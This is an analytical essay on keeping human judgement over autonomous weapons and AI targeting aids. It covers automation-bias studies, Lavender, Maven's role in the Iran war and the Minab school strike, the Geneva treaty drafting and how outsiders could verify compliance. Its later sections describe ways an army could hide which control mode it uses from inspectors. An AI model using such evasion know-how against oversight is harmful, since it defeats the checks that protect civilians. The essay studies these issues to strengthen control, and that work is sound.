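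The same task produced clearer evidence on soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports results from 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the task in May 2025. It compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent.

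Those percentages count every trial in the comparison, including the ones where the advice was right. The trials with wrong advice are a better guide to what happens when software makes a mistake. In those trials, after adjusting for other differences, the cadets followed the advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. They describe these as trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The cadets should have had roughly 260 such trials, but Kahn and colleagues counted 516, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 45 percent may therefore include many trials where people kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

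The results suggest that training may help, but the study can't show that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The experiment didn't put them under fire or test whether they would notice something the AI had missed.

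The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true. But if the battery's screen labels the software "tested" when the tests took place in a desert and the battery is now in a town, well-trained operators may trust it too much.

Both experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice. The battery's screen might instead show a box labelled "launcher" from the start, and operators who see the label first may never form their own view. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best remedies make people check the output independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. They also cite a review that found people make more of these errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. So as the battery's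 software improves, its rare mistakes may become harder to catch.

Crews can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training operators only to doubt the software would make such mistakes more likely, so the planted tests should include cases where the software is right and the operator's first impression is wrong.

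### Permission to refuse

Operators who doubt a machine must still be willing to override it. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp expect people to hesitate because they fear that their own judgement is wrong, and to hesitate more as the machine's record improves. Jensen and Sharp want armies to tell crews repeatedly that intervening is sometimes right.

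They also want to hold people responsible for interventions that turn out badly, unless the circumstances justified them. That standard is fair in principle, since soldiers answer for their other decisions too. But suppose the battery's army investigates an operator who refused to strike a real launcher that later fired on a village. When another operator approves a strike on a lorry, the army doesn't investigate, because the software had labelled the lorry a launcher. Operators would soon learn that approving is safer for them. To prevent this, the army could review a random sample of approvals as strictly as it reviews refusals.

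The screen's design can also influence the decision. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, a tired operator with 39 more candidates to check has a reason to approve. Testers can measure this effect by changing the buttons for half the crews and comparing how many planted errors each half refuses.

### When the link fails

The battery's contract already specifies what a munition does if the link fails before the commander confirms a target. If the link fails after confirmation, continuing risks hitting a bus that has just arrived, but breaking off lets an enemy protect any launcher by jamming the link. One compromise is to continue only if the last clear picture is recent, for example less than 20 seconds old. The commander should know the rule before confirming.

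A frozen video feed is more dangerous than a blank screen because operators may think it is live. The display can show the image's age and disable the approve button when the image is too old. Testers should delay and freeze the feed, as well as cut it, to see whether anyone approves a target from an old image.

Not attacking is a safe default for the battery because missing a launcher is usually less serious than destroying a bus. It isn't safe for a Patriot unit protecting a city from ballistic missiles. The safer default there may be to keep firing within limits a commander set in advance, such as firing only at objects that move too fast to be aircraft.

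### Targeting software in Gaza

Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. According to Kahn and colleagues, they generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Gospel mainly proposes buildings as targets, and the Israeli military has said publicly that it uses the system to produce targets faster. Lavender, which deals with people, is the system in dispute.

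In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the AI system Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, mostly to check that the target was male.

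The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required.

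Outsiders can't settle this without records of how long analysts spent and what they looked at. But the later account also describes a way for the human role to fail. If commanders accept less certain targets, more of the candidates are wrong before anyone reviews them. If 20 percent of the battery's 40 candidates were wrong instead of 10 percent, 1.6 wrong targets an hour would get through instead of 0.8, even with four minutes to review each candidate. The operators would be just as careful, and the extra errors would result from their superiors' decision.

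### Maven and the school in Minab

The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

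A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, close to the battery's 40, but this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Central Command has far more than two operators, and officials had been developing potential targets for several years. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that they added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time for review "exceedingly small" but gives no measurements.

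The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven combined data from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into one picture, found the best-placed unit to strike each target and drafted options for the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Accounts differ on whether AI also proposed the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

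One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to about 180, and most of the dead were children. Two officials told The Intercept that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The White House maintained that all targets in the war were legitimate military targets. On 19 May Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them by late November.

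Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes from leaks. In September US media reported that the investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays the details. The site had once been a military facility, but by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

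Other sources told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that people, not AI, were at fault. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. The two accounts are compatible. People had let the records go out of date, and some also assumed the software would notice.

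Reviewers who had only the old record would have had a catch rate close to zero for this error, whether they had one minute, four minutes or an hour. They needed a source independent of the one that had produced the target. A targeting screen could show the dates of the newest image and the last human check, and block approval until somebody had compared the site with a recent image. Testers could plant a few sites whose use had changed and count how many the reviewers caught.

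Large staff cuts may also have made such errors harder to catch. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Most of those 2,000 were probably not checking whether buildings had become schools, but a staff of 20 has far fewer people who might happen to know that one had.

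There is little evidence on whether Maven has made strikes more or less accurate. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has probably improved since, and these figures measure object recognition in images, which was not the failure reported at Minab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that the system had reduced civilian harm.

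Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, says that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors. He adds that armed forces rarely ask for features that help prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. An army that wanted the date check would have to put it in the requirements.

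### Signs that approval has become a formality

An army can look for these problems before a mistaken strike exposes them. Most of the signs are in data the software could store anyway, but each sign can also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | What to measure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | Time from first display to approval, by difficulty | The crew studied the target earlier |
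| Hardly anyone refuses | Refusals compared with the software's known error rate | The software is very accurate, or somebody has already removed the errors |
| Checks get shorter as the queue grows | Time per candidate at quiet and busy times | The extra candidates are easier |
| Nobody opens a second source | Share of approvals in which someone looked at raw video or a recent map | The first view was enough, as it may be in an empty desert |
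| Planted errors get through | Share caught, by type of error | The fakes were unrealistically subtle |
| Only refusals lead to questions | Follow-up after refusals and after approvals | Refusals are rarer, so each one gets more attention |

The commander who approved 200 proposals in a row at about three seconds each shows several of these signs. Suppose no operator had filtered the proposals first. If 10 percent were wrong and the commander caught 80 percent of the errors, there should have been about 16 refusals, and the chance of none would be less than one in a million. If only 1 percent were wrong, the same commander would approve all 200 about one time in five. The army therefore can't interpret an unbroken run of approvals until it has measured how often the software is wrong. The three-second approval time is stronger evidence than the lack of refusals, because an operator in the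 12-second example would only just have noticed the warning by then.

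## Writing the obligation into a treaty

Without a treaty, an army that finds its commander approving strikes in three seconds can retrain the commander or ignore the problem, and other governments have no say. A treaty would oblige the army to keep a certain human role, and other governments could accuse it of a breach if it didn't. How easily they could prove the breach would depend on how negotiators worded the obligation. If the treaty required a person to approve each target, evidence could settle whether a munition hit a vehicle that nobody had approved. If it only required judgement suited to the context, lawyers could argue for years about whether a commander had exercised it.

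### Five rules for one battery

Negotiators have five main options, and they can combine them.

| Rule | What the battery could do | How precisely another state could describe a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every attack | Use Approve only | Very precisely: a strike on a target that nobody had approved |
| A person supervises and can stop each attack | Use Approve or Veto | Precisely, if the treaty sets a minimum override window |
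| Limits on target type, area, duration and number of engagements | Use any setting within the limits | Precisely, if the treaty gives figures |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Use any setting against launchers | Fairly precisely: the software stores a description of a person as a target |
| Human judgement and control suited to the context | Use any setting that its government thinks suitable | Only by arguing about the circumstances and what the crew knew |

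A rule that a person must approve every attack would make breaches clearest. It would also outlaw the automatic guns that shoot down missiles, so states would need an exception, perhaps for munitions in flight with nobody on board. The rule would not stop a commander from rushing, because someone who gave 200 approvals at three seconds each would still comply. A treaty could add conditions, such as the 20 seconds of live video in the battery's contract, but governments would then have to agree on each number.

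A rule on supervision needs numbers too. If a treaty required an override window of at least 15 seconds, Veto would violate it with a 12-second window. Because several warnings can arrive at once, the treaty would also have to limit how many one person handles, and specify what munitions do when an enemy jams the link. Otherwise, a government could blame jamming for any strike that nobody could stop.

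The limit on engagements may do more to protect civilians than the limits on area and time, though those are easy to state. Suppose 12 milk lorries stand in the commander's box and the software mistakes each for a launcher. Under Free, the battery could destroy all 12. If the commander had to renew the authorisation after every three strikes, somebody might notice the mistake while nine lorries were still intact. The crew could apply this limit without a data link by launching three munitions at a time, though someone would have to find out what the first three had hit. Norway's delegate called such a cap "very practical" in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the Geneva talks.

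The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would hardly affect the battery while it targets launchers. Some target descriptions would be hard to classify, since a weapon that targets motorcycles, for example, also targets their riders in practice.

The general standard can adapt to circumstances. A commander may be right to use Free in an empty desert and Approve in a town, and no single number would fit both places. But each government would decide for itself what suits the context, at least until another state objected.

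For strikes on vehicles and buildings, the best core rule is that a person must approve every attack, with a narrow exception for missile defence. There is usually time for a person to decide on these strikes, and other states could cite a lack of approval as a violation. The drafters in Geneva instead chose the general standard and supported it with a list of limits.

### The text of December 2025

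The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 as a basis for the talks and kept revising it. *Rolling text* (2025), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), is the version of 18 December 2025. It was provisional, on the understanding that states had agreed on nothing until they had agreed on everything.

Its prohibitions mostly repeat existing law, including the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons whose effects users cannot limit. The central sentence on the human role is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States "should" ensure this through five measures, among others. The battery could meet all five measures under Free, with its data links off.

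| Measure in the December text | How the battery could meet it under Free |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, a human assessment of the legal obligations, and regard for ethics | The commander and a lawyer assess the plan before launch |
| Effects that users can anticipate and control, with limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Only launchers, for two hours, inside one box, with at most 12 strikes |
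| No significant change by the system to its own mission without a person | The software stays fixed after launch |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Unused munitions destroy themselves after two hours |
| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | The box on the map, and launchers |

Because the drafters wrote "and/or", a timer is enough for Free. If they had written "and", Free would also need a working link so that somebody could switch the munitions off.

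Using the Free setting in a busy town would still break the rules, because nobody could limit its effects there as the law requires. The December text therefore restricts where an army may use the setting more than the setting itself. Schmitt and Thurnher read existing law in much the same way.

No clause requires a person to approve each attack, and none provides for outside verification. States would review their own weapons, exchange their practices voluntarily and investigate incidents through "effective internal mechanisms". The text says little about commanders who must decide quickly. States should mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" and provide screens that people can understand, but the GGE on LAWS set neither a minimum decision time nor a share of errors that a crew must catch.

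The text covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it excludes some of the failures in earlier examples. It would not cover a battery that could run only in Approve mode, even if its commander approved engagements carelessly, or a decision-support system such as Maven. If a treaty kept this scope and people approved a strike on a school based on an outdated record, only ordinary international humanitarian law would apply.

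### Control before judgement

UNODA lists another rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft final report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September. The July draft kept the phrase "human judgement and control". According to Norway's delegate, it also made clear that the phrase does not necessarily mean constant, direct human control.

During the group's last week of meetings, from 31 August to 4 September, In den Bosch suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate thought people could easily read the original wording as a demand for ongoing control over a weapon in operation. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, choose its settings and decide to activate it. Britain's delegate argued that armed forces rely on many controls besides a person at a console,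 and that the judgement that applies the law must stay human. Pakistan's delegate objected that if "human" described only the judgement, somebody could conclude that a machine may control itself.

The chair's next sentence, which caused more trouble, allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Suppose the battery's commander decides at noon that a two-hour search under Free will be lawful, and at 12:40 three buses drive into the box. Norway feared that, under this wording, the decision at noon would be enough, although the duty of constant care requires a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan made the same point more sharply, arguing that a commander can take every care beforehand and still be unable to restrain the weapon afterwards.

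Ireland proposed that people must also be able to act on their judgement for as long as the system is operating. Singapore's delegate replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway answered that the proposal required people to be able to carry out a new judgement whenever the law called for one, not to keep constant control.

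Singapore is right about missiles, but its example doesn't help the battery's government, because a munition that circles for two hours leaves plenty of time for a new decision. Drafters could cover both cases by requiring that a human be able to intervene whenever there is time. Israel wanted to delete the chair's sentence for the opposite reason. It feared that the sentence would require a human determination for each use.

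Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were duties or suggestions. The ICRC regarded all of them as a minimum, and thought they were flexible enough to fit any operation because they set no maximum area or time. Canada, Israel and others saw them as tools from which states would choose. Bangladesh's delegate warned that phrases such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. The chair's wording made the list neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway's delegate called "quite clever". This wording may have been the only way to keep the list, but a state accused of ignoring a measure could answer that it had never been required to follow it.

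The chair's version also dropped the limit on the number of engagements, since the "scale of operation" already covered it. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked to restore it because it gives commanders something concrete. The ICRC also wanted to bring back an earlier rule restricting targets to those that are military by nature. Even the ICRC did not ask for a person to approve every attack. It held that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself.

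### Capability, not purpose

The group also had to agree on which weapons it was discussing. Paragraph 25 of the final report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, In den Bosch explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph, so the makers' intended purpose and the system's primary function make no difference. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria but did not adopt them.

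On this reading, the battery is an autonomous weapon system because its software can run Free, even if the makers intended only Approve and crews have only ever used Approve. A programme manager could not avoid the rules by describing the weapon differently. The Pentagon has put more weight on how a weapon is used. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the group, explained that the same missile could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether an operator had picked out a particular tank.

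Capability is a good test for hardware, which takes time to change, but a less certain one for software. Suppose the army deletes Free from the battery but keeps an update that would restore it in ten minutes. The chair's explanation does not settle whether the battery is still "capable" of attacking by itself. If it is, so is almost any guided munition with a camera and a good enough computer. If it isn't, a government can take a weapon out of the category by deleting a file, then restore the file when a war starts.

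Paragraph 25 treats a weapon differently if people have chosen a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch took this to mean a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the system makes its own choice. On that reading, the commander who draws a box and enters "rocket launchers" has not taken the munitions out of the category. The Pentagon's definitions make nearly the same distinction, which may help explain why the United States could accept the paragraph. In 2024 the United States told the UN that a definition was not strictly necessary, but that the lack of one was leading states towards different outcomes.

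### What states removed in the last two days

On the morning of 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft that left out a paragraph from the December text. Under that paragraph, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. The matter was left to future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

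Most of the delegates who spoke that day could nevertheless accept the draft, according to the United Nations transcript. Canada and South Korea were willing to accept it unchanged. Switzerland's delegate called it the minimum and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. The American delegate thought it dealt well with prohibitions and gave a strong enough basis for further work, but wanted to check that it stated the law correctly. Russia's delegate called it a step in the right direction that still needed fine-tuning.

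By the next day, it was no longer clear that the states would agree on anything, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported.

The fullest account of that day comes from a Washington Post report of 26 September, which IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, almost double the number many other countries had sent. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*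 (2026) separately lists what the document lost. A week later, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, France's delegate named more gaps, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

| Missing from the final report | Who reported it | In the December text? |
|---|---|---|
| References to design and development | Human Rights Watch | Yes |
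| Ethical considerations | Human Rights Watch and IANS | Yes |
| International law beyond IHL | Human Rights Watch | Yes |
| Limits on a system changing its own mission | France | Yes |
| Legal review of modified systems | France | Yes |
| Predictability and reliability | Human Rights Watch and IANS | Not in those words |
| Explainability and traceability | Human Rights Watch | No |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | IANS | Not in those words |

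Campaigners have objected strongly to the loss of "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable", but none of those words was in the December text, which called for users to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects and understand its limitations. The words were added during 2026 and then removed. One delegate had already pointed out, in another United Nations transcript, that they have separate technical meanings, and that what matters is whether a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform a person's judgement. According to In den Bosch, the final report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons.

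The loss of design and development is more serious, as is the loss of reviews for modified systems. The agreed elements would no longer call for engineers to take the human role into account from the start. Nor would they call for a new legal review if an update to the battery changed how its software recognises launchers, or added Free. The American delegate said at the preparatory meeting that the group had run out of time on when and how to review modifications, so this gap may not be permanent.

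The reported deletion of human review is the hardest to assess. A rule that a person must look at each target before an attack would have excluded Free and come close to requiring approval of every attack. Human Rights Watch does not list such a rule. The closest requirement in the December text is for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which a commander could complete before launch. In the final week, the draft still combined an assessment of legal and ethical considerations with the chain of command, and Israel asked the chair to keep only the opening sentence. The deleted provision was probably a version of that clause, which required less than the news reports suggest.

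How far the scope narrowed is also open to dispute. Human Rights Watch says it changed from all international law to IHL alone, but In den Bosch described the final standard as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway's delegate had understood similar American wording to include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

The final report characterises the weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with the law, and affirms that compliance requires control and human judgement. Neither the chair's summary nor the delegates' later statements mention approval of each attack or outside verification. France's delegate appears in the transcript to list "verification measures" among the report's contents, but this is probably an interpreter's error, because the French word *contrôle* can mean either control or checking. Campaigners also say the text does not go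 far enough on weapons designed to strike people, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*.

### The reasons governments give

Russia opposes new restrictions most openly. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that nobody had given a convincing reason for preventive bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Under that approach, the battery's government could choose Free and call the box on the map its form of control.

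The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and wanted flexibility on human judgement even in a non-binding text, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports. It has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Part of its argument is that states belong to different treaties, and a text that presents a policy idea as existing law could bind a government to something it never accepted. That is a fair reason to correct a sentence about the law, but it doesn't explain why a non-binding text should leave out ethics, since nobody would mistake an ethical consideration for a rule of IHL.

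The American delegate praised the final paragraphs on control and human judgement and asked for several more years of work, with extra sessions and expert subgroups. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply international humanitarian law to these weapons.

Turkey joined the consensus but recorded a long list of conditions. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it accepts each "must" in the report only where it already has that obligation. It does not regard control and human judgement as a new legal standard, or as a requirement for direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also rejected any duty to share source code, and it opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. If every state attached the same conditions, the elements would not change what the battery may do.

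In den Bosch told Reuters, in a March report carried by ThePrint, that supporters of a treaty see gaps in accountability under existing law. Austria's delegate also argued that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way and so weaken it. Austria said the September outcome fell well below its expectations and blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations. It still wanted to negotiate from the text, arguing that another round of discussion would not resolve what the group had left open.

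Human Rights Watch also lowered its standard for the text within days, without changing its aim. On 1 September it urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and said in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that anything less "would undo the progress". States then adopted a weaker text, which the organisation called a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Campaigners who want a treaty gain little by rejecting the only text that all the major military powers in the CCW have accepted.

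The ICRC shares that aim, and its president and the UN secretary-general have jointly called on states to conclude negotiations as soon as possible. Although the ICRC regards human control as an existing duty, some of its proposals go beyond current law. Under IHL, an army may attack enemy soldiers, as well as civilian buildings that the enemy is using, but the ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from attacking either.

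Britain, France and Germany are working for an agreement within the CCW. Britain's delegate wanted a new mandate with broad support and stressed controls over the whole life of a weapon. France favours prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest. It could support a mandate to negotiate but offered to accept whatever could win consensus. Germany had joined France, Belgium and Singapore in a working paper on the next steps. Panama's delegate cited the paper for the option of using Article 8 of the convention, which governs new protocols.

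China's delegate said little in September beyond supporting the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept. Earlier Chinese proposals were narrow. In a 2022 working paper, China described autonomous weapons as unacceptable if they combined several features, including being impossible to stop after launch, striking indiscriminately and continuing to learn in unexpected ways. The battery under Free has only the first of these three, so such a ban would probably not affect it.

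### The Review Conference and the counts

The group had recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. JURIST reported that it gave the group two more years to draft but did not settle the legal form.

This is closer to what the United States and India had requested in September than to what Austria and South Africa wanted. Treaty supporters avoided a mandate that ruled a treaty out, but the mandate that had just expired had also left the nature of the instrument open. Switzerland's delegate had warned that merely renewing that mandate would not match the urgency of the issue. Panama's delegate had suggested that if states did continue as before, they should at least cut the group's meetings to five days a year.

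Campaigners often point out that most states want a treaty. Whether that is true depends on the count.

| When | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | A General Assembly resolution asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views |
| December 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions | A General Assembly resolution to hold consultations in New York |
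| September 2025 | 42 states | Readiness to negotiate from the rolling text |
| August 2026 | Over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties | Readiness to negotiate from the text then under discussion |
| September 2026 | 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties | Support for moving to negotiations |

The General Assembly figures are the largest because all UN members can vote there and the resolutions required little. A government that wants only to talk could vote for either. The later figures are campaigners' counts, based on what governments had said in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* gives the 2025 figure, Stop Killer Robots (2026) the August figure, and Human Rights Watch the September figure. These counts are better evidence of support for a treaty, but they don't show which rules those states would accept, since a government can be ready to negotiate from a text and still want to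 weaken it.

By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, about 55 percent, had declared their support. That is a majority, as Human Rights Watch points out, but the parties decide by consensus. Even under the two-thirds majority that Rosert proposes, a vote with all 128 present would need 86 in favour, 16 more than had declared support. The 70 would be enough only if no more than 105 parties voted.

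## What an outsider can and cannot see

Suppose the battery's government accepted a treaty rule that a person must approve every attack. A neighbouring state would want to know whether the crew uses Approve. It could count the battery's munitions from a distance, but the rule doesn't limit their number. The human role depends on software, a setting and the crew's habits, which photographs don't show.

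### Why missiles were easier

States have had the most success limiting weapons that are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build one and usually worked in the open. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the British Admiralty's view that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts in such matters". The United States and the Soviet Union later limited missiles in fixed silos, once they could count them by satellite.

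Some Cold War treaties covered whole classes of missile, although governments were mainly worried about nuclear warheads. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) notes that outsiders could see a missile more easily than they could establish what it carried. The equivalent for the battery would be a ban on all loitering munitions of its size, which would outlaw both Approve and Free. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to check. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and he doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

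*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Long-range ballistic missiles are distinctive and have few uses, and states have managed to limit them. Drones are in what the paper calls the "dead zone", where military and civilian versions look alike, the technology is widely used, and agreements have almost always failed. The neighbour's task is even harder, because it already knows that the battery is a weapon and has to tell two military uses of it apart.

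### Seven ways to watch the battery

| Source | What the neighbour learns | Can it tell Approve, Veto and Free apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | How many vehicles there are, where they are and when they train | No |
| Signals | When the crew and the munitions exchange data | Sometimes, if the army isn't disguising its traffic |
| Exercises | How fast the battery reacts and how many targets it handles at once | It can rule out careful approval, but hasty approval looks like Veto |
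| Export brochures | What the maker wants buyers to believe | No, though a brochure may reveal that a mode exists |
| Captured wreckage | Sensors, chips, radios and perhaps software | Rarely |
| Published doctrine | What crews are supposed to do | Only on paper |
| Insiders | Which setting a crew used, and how carefully it checked | Yes, if they were there and are telling the truth |

Radio signals can reveal more than pictures. Under Approve, video comes down from the munition and a command goes up before each strike. Under Veto, a warning comes down, and the crew lets the strike go ahead by sending nothing. Under Free, the data links are off. A neighbour might recognise these patterns without breaking the encryption, but the army could send dummy commands to disguise them.

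Jamming is a tougher test. If the neighbour jams the link for an hour and the munitions still strike vehicles that arrived during that hour, nobody can have approved those targets. The crew could have been using either Veto or Free, because under Veto a strike also goes ahead if nobody answers. The neighbour can run this test only during a war, and it would lose vehicles.

Altmann names two possible signs of cheating in combat: reactions that seem too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could control. Observers at an exercise could look for the same signs. The battery's contract requires 20 seconds of live video before each confirmation, so one commander needs at least four minutes to confirm 12 targets one after another. If 12 vehicles appear together and the munitions hit them all within a minute, the commander can't have followed that rule. But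 a commander who spends three seconds on each target would finish in 36 seconds, and observers couldn't distinguish that from Veto. An army that knows it is being observed can also select Approve during the exercise.

Brochures and official fact sheets are most informative about uncontroversial weapons. Sari cites the US Navy's public page on its Phalanx gun when describing systems that can engage without operator input. Public descriptions of newer weapons can be vaguer. For example, JURIST's account of Bullfrog does not make clear who fires. A brochure may also describe software that the buyer later replaces. In February 2026 the US Air Force publicly validated a common reference architecture for autonomy, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026). Such architectures generally make it easier to change the software without changing the aircraft.

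Outsiders can judge an army against its published doctrine. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an earlier version of the Pentagon's directive, under which a weapon must complete its engagements in the time its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more human input. An outsider who read this would know how an American weapon should behave, but not whether a particular unit had a waiver or ignored the rule.

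Wreckage may contain a chip that can run image-recognition software. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) proposes that inspectors look for such chips and trace which parts of a weapon they control. But the battery's munitions need such a chip even under Approve, to recognise and follow launchers. A missing radio receiver would be more revealing, since nobody could then approve a target by radio after launch. Even if engineers recovered the software intact, the approval check might be in the control vehicle, which they hadn't captured. Mittelsteadt adds that even talented engineers can't always decipher code that a machine-learning process has written.

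An insider could answer questions that all the other sources leave open, including whether the commander looked at the screen. But no government can count on finding one. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years. Coe and Vaynman write that what it hid was discovered only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. A government can also contradict its insiders, as Israel's military did when intelligence officers described Lavender.

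Tips are useful when inspectors can follow them up. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), international inspectors looking for secret nuclear sites receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and then investigate. A nuclear facility is hard to remove before they arrive, but the battery's crew could switch from Free to Approve even as inspectors reached the site.

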